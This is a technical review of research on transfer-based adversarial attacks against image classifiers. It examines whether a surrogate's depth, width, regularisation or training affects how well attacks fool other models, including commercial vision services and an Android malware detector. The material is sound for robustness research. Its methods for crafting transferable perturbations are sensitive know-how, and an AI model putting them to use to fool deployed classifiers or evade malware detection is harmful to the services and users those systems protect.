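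### ResNet depth against commercial services

Mao and colleagues attacked commercial vision services using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 as surrogates. For objects, depth made almost no difference. After controlling for the service, attack and training method, the misclassification rates with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were within 0.2 percentage points of the rate with ResNet-18. Adding depth to the regression left R², the share of variation in the results that the regression explains, unchanged at 0.899.

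This null result is fairly informative because the standard error was only about 0.3 points, so an average difference of much more than one point would have shown up. But the average covers every service, attack and training method, and differences in opposite directions would cancel out. This may have happened, because when Mao and colleagues let the effect of depth vary with the training method, ResNet-50 did about two points worse on augmented images than the separate effects of depth and augmentation would predict.

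On the face task, adversarial examples from shallower surrogates transferred better. Compared with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 lowered the services' error rates for female and male faces by a little under one percentage point each, and ResNet-50 lowered them by about two. The services made these errors on only about 6% to 7% of the adversarial images, so ResNet-50's attacks succeeded roughly a quarter less often than ResNet-18's.

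The results so far fit a weak version of the rule that small surrogates are better, in which greater depth either hurts transfer or has no effect. But Mao and colleagues ran two further experiments on the object task and concluded that transfer is best at an intermediate depth.

In one experiment, they attacked a VGG-16 they had trained themselves. They paired the surrogates by attack and pretraining status, and compared the misclassification rates within each pair. ResNet-34 did better than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). In the other experiment, they attacked the commercial services with VGG surrogates. The misclassification rates for VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 percentage points of VGG-11's, while VGG-16's was 7.8 points higher than VGG-11's.

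### Is there a best depth?

Adversarial examples may plausibly transfer best from surrogates of intermediate depth. A network that is too shallow may learn the task badly, and one that is too deep may have gradients that other models don't share. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for surrogates of a fixed architecture, between the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. If extra depth improved similarity but reduced smoothness, an intermediate depth would be best.

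The two experiments are weak evidence for a peak at middle depths. If depth made no difference and the networks varied only for unrelated reasons, the middle network would rank first a third of the time in the experiment with three depths, and one of the two middle networks would rank first half the time in the experiment with four. Both experiments would therefore show a peak in the middle about one time in six.

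The p-values don't resolve this objection, because they are calculated as if results from the same network were independent. The test against the local VGG-16 has 18 comparisons (nine attacks in each of two pretraining settings) but only two trained networks at each depth. If one of the ResNet-34s happened to be an unusually good surrogate, all nine attacks that used it would transfer better. The problem is worse in the VGG experiment, where all 36 results for each depth come from a single network.

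The VGG results also count against depth as the cause. VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 transfer almost equally well, and only VGG-16 does clearly better. If transfer rose with depth to a peak and then fell, at least one of VGG-13 and VGG-19 should also do somewhat better than VGG-11. The pattern looks more like a peculiarity of VGG-16 or of the services. VGG-16 is a popular base for other vision models, and a service built on it would be unusually easy to fool with VGG-16's examples. Results broken down by service could test that explanation.

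Measuring how much of a difference between depths is due to chance requires training several surrogates that differ only in their random starting weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) takes this approach with 102 classifiers that share an architecture and training data, using two as surrogates and 100 as targets. It generates 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate, with matching attack settings, and counts how often the two versions of an example have the same outcome. Even five or six training runs of VGG-16 would show whether a 7.8-point advantage persists across different starting weights.

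ResNets of different depths can also differ in their building block. ResNet-34 is the deepest ResNet with two-convolution blocks, and ResNet-50 is the shallowest with three-convolution blocks, so a drop in transfer between them may be due entirely to the change of block rather than the 16 extra layers.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers (ViTs) divide an image into patches and process them through a series of attention blocks, in which each patch draws information from all the others. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compares three ViTs from the DeiT family, DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, which have 5, 22 and 86 million parameters. All three have twelve blocks, but each size is twice as wide as the one before, so the comparison tests width, whereas the ResNet experiments mainly vary depth.

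The researchers attacked nine targets, four convolutional networks and five transformers, with a perturbation budget of 16. They used FGSM, ten-step PGD and two stronger ten-step attacks, MIM and DIM. MIM adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and DIM also randomly transforms the image before computing the gradient.

Each attack had two versions. The usual version raises the loss at the model's final output. The other raises the loss after all twelve blocks at once. This is possible because each block of a ViT produces a summary of the image, called the class token, in the same format, so the final classifier can be applied to it after any block. Both versions use the same model weights. The table shows the average success rate over the nine targets, in percent.

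| Attack | DeiT-T | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | DeiT-T, all blocks | DeiT-S, all blocks | DeiT-B, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.5 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| PGD | 36.8 | 40.4 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 |
| DIM | 73.7 | 69.4 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 83.6 |

With the usual FGSM, adversarial examples from the smallest surrogate, DeiT-T, transferred best to every target. The mid-sized DeiT-S was best on average with PGD, and DeiT-T was best on average with DIM. With MIM, DeiT-T and DeiT-S were nearly equal, at 60.2% and 60.9%, and the largest surrogate, DeiT-B, was lower at 56.5%. When the attack used all the blocks, the order under DIM reversed and DeiT-B was best.

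This reversal is the strongest evidence in these studies against a fixed relation between size and transfer. With the same three networks, targets and images, changing how the gradient was computed turned the largest model's 8.6-point disadvantage into a 7.2-point advantage. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the poor transfer from large ViTs came from weak attacks rather than weak features.

They strengthened the attack further by adding a small module after each block and training these modules for one pass through ImageNet to help the final classifier use the earlier summaries. DIM then averaged 76.4% from DeiT-T, 86.1% from DeiT-S and 87.2% from DeiT-B. This version is less useful for comparing sizes because the added modules also change the surrogate.

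The best surrogate size also depended on the target. With standard PGD, DeiT-T's examples fooled T2T-7, a small transformer, 53.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for DeiT-S's. Against the larger T2T-24, DeiT-S's examples succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for DeiT-T's.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) concludes that adding attention blocks makes a model more robust to transferred attacks. It is another source for the view that transfer declines as ViTs grow, but its finding is about the model as a target and gives no reason to prefer a small surrogate.

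### Newer attacks on ResNets

More recent attacks that use ResNet surrogates also give mixed results on size. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) presents an attack that combines gradients from transformed copies of the image. Against at least seven targets, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, two Inception networks and the transformer Swin, it succeeded more often with ResNet-18 as the surrogate than with ResNet-101. The paper's explanation is that such attacks depend both on the surrogate's capacity and on how differently its early layers respond to the copies. If the responses are too similar, combining the gradients helps little.

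In one comparison in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), adversarial examples from the larger surrogate transferred better. BFA, an existing attack used as a baseline, fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 in 49.5% of cases with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 66.6% with ResNet-152. Both surrogates use three-convolution blocks, so the change in block design between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 doesn't affect the comparison. This is only one target, but ResNet-152 has three times as many layers, and its 17-point advantage is hard to reconcile with advice to avoid deep surrogates.

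### Why larger surrogates sometimes do worse

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a larger surrogate's adversarial examples sometimes transfer less well. These explanations imply different results when attackers change the number of steps or how they compute the gradient.

Overfitting to the surrogate is one possible explanation for why larger surrogates transfer worse, but most of the evidence is against it. An attack with many steps can exploit details that only the surrogate has, and a larger network may have more of them. If this were the cause, the disadvantage of large surrogates should be small for single-step attacks and grow with the number of steps. But Wu and colleagues found a strong effect of depth on MNIST with single-step FGSM. Among the DeiT models, going from one step to ten lowered the smallest surrogate's average success by 8.7 points and raised the largest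 one's by 2.9.

The DeiT result better fits a second explanation, that the attacks are too short for large models. Earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite found large networks somewhat harder to fool directly. One step may then fail to fool a large surrogate, and a perturbation that fails on the surrogate is less likely to work on other models. If so, more steps should close the gap. Between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, the gap narrowed against only some targets. Going from one step to five cut ResNet-18's lead from 7.9 points to 2.3 against DenseNet-121, and turned a 1.3-point lead into a 7.4-point deficit against DenseNet-161. But against VGG-13, its lead grew from 12.9 points to 16.4. Short attacks can't be the whole explanation, especially as ResNet-34 still led ResNet-152 against both VGGs after 100 steps.

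A third possibility is that deeper networks have noisier gradients, an effect related to shattered gradients. If so, averaging the gradients should help deep surrogates more. When Wu and colleagues averaged them, ResNet-152 gained 27.3 points and ResNet-34 gained 23.8, on average over the three shared targets. However, they also reduced the number of steps from 100 to five, so the larger gain for ResNet-152 could come from the averaging or from stopping before the perturbation overfitted.

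An experiment could distinguish these explanations by running attacks with ordinary and averaged gradients for the same numbers of steps, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100, and recording success on both the surrogate and the targets. If large surrogates need longer attacks, success on the surrogate and the targets should rise together as steps increase. If the perturbation overfits, the surrogate's loss should keep rising after transfer starts to fall. If gradient noise is the problem, averaging should help a large surrogate more than a small one, even at the first step.

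The experiment would also have to control how each surrogate was trained. *Going Further* (2023) found that seven training methods that favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, produce better surrogates. One of them, a strong form of sharpness-aware minimisation, improved transfer but performed about as well as standard training on ordinary images. Transfer can therefore change a good deal with no change in size and little change in accuracy. If the larger network's training led it to a sharper minimum, the resulting drop in transfer would look like an effect of size.

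Training length raises a similar problem. When Miller and Vosoughi varied the learning rate for ResNet-18, the best epoch for transfer was between 30 and 35 for some settings and between 60 and 65 for others, while the networks counted as fully trained only at epochs 80 to 89. If the best epoch also shifts with size, a comparison of fully trained networks tests some sizes longer after their best epoch than others. A study could remove that difference by saving checkpoints throughout training, choosing each size's best epoch on one set of targets, and comparing the sizes on another.

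## Capacity as complexity of the learned function

The advice to pick a "simple" surrogate comes largely from Demontis and colleagues. In their transfer experiments, "simple" means strongly regularised and doesn't refer to the number of layers or parameters.

### What raises the target's loss

A short calculation shows where a surrogate's complexity could matter. Let ℓ be the target's loss on an image x, and let g be the target's input gradient there. If the attack changes the pixels by δ and the loss is roughly linear near x, then

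ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g

The dot product δ · g multiplies each pixel change by the matching gradient entry and adds up the results. An attacker who knew g would choose δ to make this sum as large as possible. Without access to the target, the attacker has only the surrogate's input gradient, ĝ, and chooses the δ that raises the surrogate's loss most. For a Euclidean budget of ε, this is a step of length ε along ĝ:

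δ̂ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Inserting this step into the target's loss gives an increase of

Δℓ ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The increase is the budget times the size of the target's input gradient times the gradient alignment, cos θ. If the attacker could use the target itself, cos θ would be 1 and the loss would rise by ε‖g‖. Gradient alignment is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's damage that a transferred attack achieves.

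In an example with two-pixel images, the target's loss is negative when it classifies an image correctly and positive when it doesn't. The original image has a loss of −0.8, and the budget is 0.5. The target's gradient is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so a direct attack would raise the loss by 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Surrogate A has the gradient (4, 3), whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.96. A's best step is (0.4, 0.3), which raises the target's loss by 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.96, to 0.16, so the attack transfers. Surrogate B has the gradient (50, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. B's best step is (0.5, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.6, to −0.2, so the target still classifies the image correctly. B's loss is ten times as steep as A's, but that doesn't help the attacker, because dividing by ‖ĝ‖ removes the length of the surrogate's gradient from the formula.

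As long as the linear approximation holds, the surrogate's accuracy, size and training can affect transfer only by changing the direction of its gradient, but this effect can be large. If the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large in Euclidean norm to match a direct attack on the target.

The formula changes a little under the maximum norm, which most of the ImageNet experiments use. FGSM moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient sign. The target's loss therefore rises by ε times a sum over pixels, which adds the absolute value of the target's gradient where the two models' gradient signs agree and subtracts it where they differ. In the example, A's signs match the target's on both pixels, so its step of (0.5, 0.5) raises the loss by 1.4, as much as a direct attack does, although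 the cosine is only 0.96.

Demontis and colleagues measured alignment for every pair of classifiers in their experiments and compared it with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. The two were significantly correlated, as the formula predicts. An attacker can't measure alignment with a hidden target, so in practice they need to know which kinds of surrogate tend to be well aligned with other models.

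### Variability over training samples

Demontis and colleagues' argument for simple surrogates rests on a further quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss. Suppose an attacker trains the same kind of surrogate many times, each time on a fresh sample of images from the same source. The variability at a given image is the variance of the loss over these surrogates:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

Here ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss, and E is the average over training samples. If four weakly regularised surrogates have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.9 on an image, the average is 1 and V is 0.65. If four strongly regularised surrogates have losses of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 on the same image, the average is again 1 but V is 0.025.

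This is the variance in the bias-variance trade-off, a standard account of prediction error. A flexible model fits even the accidents of its training sample, so its predictions vary a lot from one sample to the next. A heavily regularised model varies less but may be wrong in the same way every time, which is called bias. Variance is harmful to an attacker because the target has learned from a different sample and probably lacks the surrogate's sample-specific maxima.

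Bias can hurt transfer too. A surrogate regularised so heavily that it ignores most of the image has a very stable loss, but its gradient may have little in common with a good target's. The variance argument therefore supports regularising a surrogate only up to some point, which cannot be determined from V alone.

V is also an imperfect measure of the gradient that an attack follows, because it tracks the loss itself. If retraining raised the loss by the same amount everywhere around an image, V would increase but the attack would not change.

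### Weak against strong regularisation

Demontis and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. They then attacked 1,000 test images with perturbation budgets of up to 5 in Euclidean norm, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment ten times with different data splits.

The surrogates came from five learning algorithms: linear support-vector machines, support-vector machines with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge regression, and the small neural network described earlier. Each algorithm produced one strongly and one weakly regularised model, with similar test accuracy. The targets also included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no gradient for an attack to follow.

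Adversarial examples from the strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average over the targets. For each algorithm, Demontis and colleagues ran a test based on how many of the ten repetitions favoured the strongly regularised version. At a budget of 1, all five p-values were below 0.01, which is possible only if, for each algorithm, the same version did better in all ten repetitions. Surrogates with more variable losses were also less effective.

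The results are impressively consistent, but the ten repetitions are less independent than the test assumes. MNIST contains about 13,800 8s and 9s, and each repetition used 12,800 of them, so the repetitions mostly split the same images in different ways. The p-values also measure how consistent the advantage was, not its size.

An attacker can try several starting points to avoid poor local maxima. For the nonlinear classifiers, Demontis and colleagues started the attack both from the original image and from a point in the direction of a random image of the other class, and strong regularisation still helped. They also used the full budget for every surrogate. A weakly regularised classifier usually misclassifies an image after a smaller change, so an attack that stopped at the first error would have changed the image less on the complex surrogates and put them at a further disadvantage.

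The surrogates didn't need much data either. Those trained on a fifth of the images, about 1,200, transferred about as well as those trained on all of them.

A second test used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, about 5,000 of them malicious. Each app was represented by 5,000 features, such as permissions, that it either has or lacks. The attack could add up to 30 features to each app but remove none, so that the malware would keep working. Adversarial examples from the strongly regularised surrogates transferred better in all ten repetitions for three of the algorithms, and in nine out of ten for logistic regression and the neural network. The result is more credible because it holds for such different data, but four of the five algorithms are not neural networks, and the one neural network is tiny by ImageNet standards.

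The advice also applies only to attacks on test inputs. When Demontis and colleagues attacked the training data instead, the best surrogates were generally those with about as much regularisation as the target, and a more variable loss even helped for some support-vector machines. They attribute this to the loss that the attacker maximises, which in this setting is fairly stable for most classifiers, so there is little variance to remove and alignment matters more.

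### Shattered gradients

Deep image classifiers can have a second kind of irregularity, which is visible in a single trained network. Their input gradients can change sharply between almost identical images, an effect called shattered gradients. Wu and colleagues suspected that these changes differ from model to model and so make an attack less transferable.

A one-pixel example shows how a barely visible ripple in the loss can mislead an attack. Suppose the loss at pixel value x is

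J(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

Overall, the loss rises with x, and the ripple never changes it by more than 0.1. But the gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which ranges from −4 to 6. The gradient is negative at about 44% of pixel values, and there an attack that takes a single small step would darken the pixel when it should brighten it.

The remedy is the averaging over noisy copies mentioned earlier. With random noise ξ added to the image, the averaged gradient is

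G(x) = E[∇J(x + ξ)]

Wu and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 pixel units out of 255, or 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, averaging over this noise shrinks the ripple's contribution to the gradient from 5 to about 0.07, so the averaged gradient is always close to 1. In practice, the attacker averages over a limited number of noisy copies. With 20 copies, the sign of the gradient in the example would still be wrong about one time in ten, and with 100 it would almost never be wrong.

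The best standard deviation for the noise was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Too little noise leaves the ripples in place, and too much averages the gradient over images so far from the original that it no longer describes the area around that image.

Wu and colleagues tested whether averaging improves alignment. They computed the cosine between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 images, for attacks from VGG-13 on VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 on VGG-13. The cosine rose steadily with the number of noisy copies.

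They also split the ordinary gradient of a ResNet-34 into a part along its averaged gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and moved one image in each direction. A small move in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small move along the averaged gradient also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the perpendicular part did not. The test used only one image, but it illustrates how both parts of the gradient can exploit real weaknesses of the surrogate when the target shares only one of those weaknesses.

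Averaging raised the success rate of ResNet-152's examples against VGG-13 from 47.7% to 71.1%. The network's layers and weights stayed the same, so at least 23 points of its poor performance came from how the attack used it. The averaged attack also took fewer steps, which could account for some of the gain. But averaging clearly helps by itself, because it also improved transfer on CIFAR-10, where both versions took five steps. There it raised the success rate of ResNet-20's examples against DenseNet from 85.9% to 97.6%, and of DenseNet's against ResNet-20 from 92.9% to 99.0%.

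Noisy gradients explain only part of the larger network's disadvantage. Averaging helped ResNet-34 too, and only narrowed the gap between the two networks against VGG-13 from 6.1 points to 3.7.

There is some evidence that the noise gets worse with depth. Against the three targets from other families, averaging helped VGG-19 by a mean of 29.5 points and VGG-13 by 24.4, so the deeper network gained more, as with the ResNets. If that pattern is real, depth hurts transfer partly by making gradients noisier, and an attacker can undo much of that harm without changing the network.

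### Smoothness against gradient similarity

Making the surrogate's loss more regular does not always improve transfer, although it did in every case so far. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* shows that changes in training that smooth the loss can also turn the surrogate's gradient away from the target's.

The study measures smoothness by the curvature of the loss, which is the fastest rate at which the input gradient changes as the image moves in any one direction. Formally, this is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. In the ripple example, the curvature reaches 250 even though the loss stays within 0.1 of a straight line. The study measures gradient similarity with the same cosine as before.

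Both quantities appear in a lower bound on transfer, adapted from the bound in *TRS*. The earlier bound used a single cap on how fast the gradient can change anywhere, and the new one uses the curvature at actual images, which never exceeds that cap. The bound also contains the surrogate's error rate and the probability that the attack fools the surrogate. The researchers kept these at reasonable levels and studied the trade-off between the first two quantities.

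They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds for each setting. Some of the surrogates learned from altered data:

- Label smoothing replaces the label "certainly a cat" with, for example, "90% a cat" and spreads the rest over the other classes.
- Cutmix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

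Other surrogates were trained on the original data with an added penalty. Input regularisation penalises large input gradients, and Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients of the network's raw class scores. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead favours flat minima. The table shows untargeted success rates in percent, each averaged over four targets, with label smoothing and cutmix at their strongest settings.

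| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, budget 4 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNette, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 81.1 | 27.1 |
| Label smoothing | 33.4 | 52.9 | 8.6 |
| Cutmix | 13.1 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| Input regularisation | 59.5 | 95.0 | 67.9 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2 | 94.1 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 75.9 | 97.1 | 52.1 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 81.0 | 98.4 | 77.3 |

Label smoothing is the clearest counterexample to the rule that smoother surrogates transfer better. It made the loss smoother on both datasets, and more so at stronger settings, yet attack success fell by 28 points on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8 and by more than two thirds on ImageNette. The surrogate's gradients had become much less similar to the targets' gradients. The researchers attribute this to the targets having learned from ordinary labels, while a surrogate trained on altered data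 ends up with different gradients. Consistent with this, methods that change the labels reduced similarity more than cutout, which only blanks out part of each image.

Adversarial training has both effects at once, and in mild doses the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity.

On CIFAR-10, the two penalties on input gradients produced much smoother surrogates than SAM did. But adversarial examples from the SAM-trained surrogates transferred better than those from the penalised ones in 23 of 24 comparisons across targets, budgets and attack goals. The gradients of SAM-trained surrogates also generally aligned best with those of surrogates trained in other ways. The exceptions were surrogates trained with input-gradient penalties or adversarial training, which resembled one another.

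On ImageNette the ranking reversed. SAM did worse than Jacobian regularisation in all 24 comparisons and worse than input regularisation in 21. The result for input regularisation is less certain, because its success rate against VGG-16 at a budget of 8 was 62.5% with an error bar of 14.3 points. In the same setting, Jacobian regularisation was far more stable, with a success rate of 68.5% and an error bar of 2.1 points, while SAM reached 58.7%. So neither smoothness nor similarity consistently determines which surrogate is best. Combining SAM with a Jacobian penalty gave better averages than either method alone in all three columns of the table.

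The perturbation budget seems to affect whether alignment or curvature matters more. According to the first-order formula, only alignment matters when the perturbation is small, but curvature matters more as the image moves further from the original. Input regularisation fits this pattern. Its lead over standard training grew from 4 points at a budget of 4 to 14 points at a budget of 8. Against DenseNet-121, it was 7 points behind at the smaller budget and 4 points ahead at the larger one.

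These experiments also provide evidence on whether accuracy predicts transfer. The researchers kept all the regularised surrogates above 90% accuracy, but surrogates within a few points of one another still differed widely in transfer. They also report that transfer was worst with the data augmentations that produced the most accurate surrogates. This extends Miller and Vosoughi's finding about training length to the choice of training data.

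Naseer and colleagues blamed weak attacks for the poor transfer from large vision transformers, but the same result from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* suggests that the usual training recipe may be partly responsible. All three sizes of DeiT share a recipe that includes cutmix and label smoothing, so the recipe could explain the differences in transfer between them only if it affects large networks more than small ones.

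### Simplicity bias in fine-tuned CLIP networks

A more recent experiment by Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the preference for simple functions inside the network. They fine-tuned two image networks from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, on CIFAR-10. The two networks, RN50 and RN101, are versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

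Before fine-tuning, they replaced the networks' standard activation function, ReLU. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. The replacement rounds off this corner by an amount set by a parameter β. At β = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU, and lower values make the corner rounder.

To check that this changed the learned function, they gradually replaced either the coarse or the fine detail of one image with that of another and measured how much the network's output varied as they did so. They took greater relative sensitivity to coarse detail as a sign of stronger simplicity bias, the preference for simple functions. For RN50, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7. For RN101, it rose from 0.57 to 0.85, though not steadily.

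Chang and colleagues then made 5,000 adversarial examples on each version of one network and tested them on the standard version of the other. The table shows the target's accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogate's β | RN50 to RN101, PGD | RN50 to RN101, FGSM | RN101 to RN50, PGD | RN101 to RN50, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55.30 | 61.87 | 53.85 | 55.87 |
| 0.9 | 54.80 | 61.11 | 54.43 | 56.79 |
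| 0.8 | 54.36 | 61.24 | 52.95 | 55.69 |
| 0.7 | 53.54 | 60.61 | 52.75 | 54.99 |

The surrogates with β = 0.7, the lowest value tested for transfer, did best in every column. The exception to the trend was RN101 at β = 0.9, whose examples transferred slightly worse than those from the ordinary ReLU network.

The improvement is small, between 0.9 and 1.8 points. With 5,000 images, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 0.7 points, and fine-tuning the same network again could easily shift the results by a similar amount. The agreement across four columns is some evidence of a real effect, but each pair of columns uses the same surrogates, so the four results are not independent.

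The attack may have transferred better mainly because it worked more often on the surrogates themselves, a simpler explanation that also fits the data. The rounder activations made the surrogates much easier to fool. Under a direct PGD attack, RN50's accuracy fell from 41.2% at β = 1 to 26.6% at β = 0.7, and RN101's fell from 33.9% to 22.7%. This explanation also fits the exception, RN101 at β = 0.9, which was slightly harder to fool than the original, as Chang and colleagues point out.

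Demontis and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both report that adversarial examples transfer better from simpler surrogates, but they mean different things by "simple", and neither means fewer parameters. Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularised classifiers have smaller input gradients and are harder to fool directly, while Chang and colleagues' networks with a stronger simplicity bias rely more on coarse detail and are easier to fool with the same attack.

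### Why results on complexity do not carry over to size

A large network can learn a smoother function than a small one. Suppose the task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones. A network with a single hidden unit can do this with 100% accuracy by computing tanh(100x), which jumps from about −1 to 1 in a narrow band around zero and has a slope of 100 at zero. A network with 1,000 hidden units can be just as accurate by computing the average of 1,000 copies of tanh(x), whose slope is never more than 1.

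Real networks don't follow a fixed order either. On CIFAR-10 images, Chang and colleagues' sensitivity ratio was about 1.1 for RN101 and 0.8 for RN50 before fine-tuning, so the deeper network had the stronger preference for coarse detail. Fine-tuning with ordinary ReLUs reversed the order without changing the number of layers, giving ratios of 0.57 for RN101 and 1.59 for RN50.

A tester therefore can't conclude from Demontis and colleagues' results that ResNet-18 will be a better surrogate than ResNet-152. That would follow only if the larger network had learned a rougher function and its gradients were no better aligned with the target's. Wu and colleagues' plain MNIST networks may well have become rougher with depth, but neither they nor Mao and colleagues, who attacked commercial services, measured curvature or variability over training samples in their depth comparisons. Without either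 measurement, a tester can't tell whether a smaller network's advantage comes from a smoother function, better-aligned gradients or differences in training unrelated to size.

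## Comparisons across many ImageNet models

Most of the experiments so far compared fewer than ten networks, and the best size depended on which ones the researchers picked. Public libraries offer hundreds of pretrained ImageNet classifiers, enough to compare dozens of surrogates at once. The groups that have done this found very large differences between surrogates, but none lists a correlation between transfer and the surrogate's accuracy or parameter count among its findings.

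### What the large studies measured

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, using 1,000 validation images. The models range from 41.5% to 82.7% in accuracy and from half a million to 144 million parameters. These ranges are wide enough to look for a correlation between transfer and accuracy or size, but the paper's conclusion about transfer concerns model families. Adversarial examples from the two VGG models transferred very well to all the other models, while most examples from other surrogates transferred only within the surrogate's own family.

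Maho and colleagues tested transfer among 48 models from 15 architectures, which gives 2,304 pairs if each model also counts as its own target. Hwang, Han and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, tested 69 models, though their aim was to measure how similar two architectures are. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 attacks, most of them with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

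| Study | Models | Attack and budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 18 | FGSM, its multi-step version and two attacks that seek the smallest change, at several settings | Share of examples the target misclassifies |
| Maho and colleagues | 48 | Three attacks designed for transfer, with no limit on the final distortion | 1 for a direct attack, 0 for a query-based one |
| Hwang and colleagues | 69 | 50-step PGD, budget 8 | Logarithm of the success rate averaged over both directions |
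| Wang and colleagues | Mostly one surrogate, 12 other targets | Over 100 attacks, budget 16 | Share of examples the target misclassifies |

The last study cannot rank surrogates, but it measures how much the choice of attack affects transfer. Both of the following results used the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so its accuracy and size were fixed. The plain ten-step attack fooled Inception-v3 17.7% of the time. The strongest attack in the benchmark, which averages over many transformed images and small random changes, fooled it 98.7% of the time.

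Wang and colleagues also warn that a model's name no longer identifies its weights. PyTorch's library has updated its ResNets with versions that were trained on more heavily augmented images and are harder to fool. Two studies using "ResNet-50" may therefore have surrogates of the same size but with different accuracy and gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that heavy augmentation badly hurt surrogates, so this could matter a lot for anyone who combines results from different years.

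### Models of nearly equal accuracy

Hwang and colleagues included only models with 79% to 83% accuracy, to keep accuracy gaps out of their comparison. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed most of the variation needed to test whether accuracy predicts transfer. The accuracies of the 18 models in Su and colleagues' study have a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with about 1.2 points for models spread evenly over a four-point range. If accuracy and transfer had a correlation of 0.6 across the 18 models, and the same linear relationship and scatter around it held in the narrow range, the correlation there would be only about 0.08.

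The score has a second limitation. If A's examples fool B at a rate of s_AB percent and B's fool A at s_BA percent, then

similarity = log[(s_AB + s_BA) / 2]

The formula weights the two directions equally, so the score doesn't show which model is the better surrogate. For Wu and colleagues' pair of DenseNet-121 and VGG-13, the success rates of 58.7% and 15.9% average 37.3%, and the natural logarithm of 37.3 is 3.6. The average and its logarithm would be the same if VGG-13 had been the stronger surrogate.

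The researchers also retrained ResNet-50 in several ways and scored the copies against one another. Copies that differed only in their random starting weights scored 4.23 on average. Copies trained with different augmentation or kinds of supervision scored 3.27, and the average over pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to typical success rates of about 69%, 26% and 15%, so changing the training recipe cut transfer between two ResNet-50s by more than half without changing the number of layers or parameters. The small vision transformer ViT-S gave similar scores.

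Hwang and colleagues also grouped the 69 models by similarity. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 fell in one group, and DeiT-S and the much larger DeiT-B in another. When the researchers fitted a model to predict similarity from 13 architectural features, the basic type of network (convolutional or transformer, for example) was the most important predictor, followed by the design of the first layers. The 13 features did not include depth, width or parameter count, so the ranking doesn't directly measure the effect of size. But the groups suggest that design usually affects similarity more than size does.

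### Why a plain success rate can mislead

Maho and colleagues object that a success rate combines two properties of an adversarial perturbation, its direction and its length. They argue that fooling a robust surrogate takes a perturbation so large that it also fools any weaker model. The surrogate therefore gets a high success rate whether or not the perturbation's direction suits the target.

Suppose the attack on a robust surrogate stops at a distortion of 12, and the attack on a fragile one stops at 2. The target misclassifies the image at a distortion of 8 along the robust surrogate's direction and at 4 along the fragile one's. The robust surrogate's example therefore succeeds and the fragile one's fails, although the fragile surrogate's direction needs half as much distortion to change the target's output.

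This bias could produce a false link between a surrogate's accuracy and how well its adversarial examples transfer. Su and colleagues found that the distortion needed to fool a model in a direct attack rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the model's error rate. An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate errs would then make the largest changes on the least accurate surrogates, and their examples would seem to transfer best.

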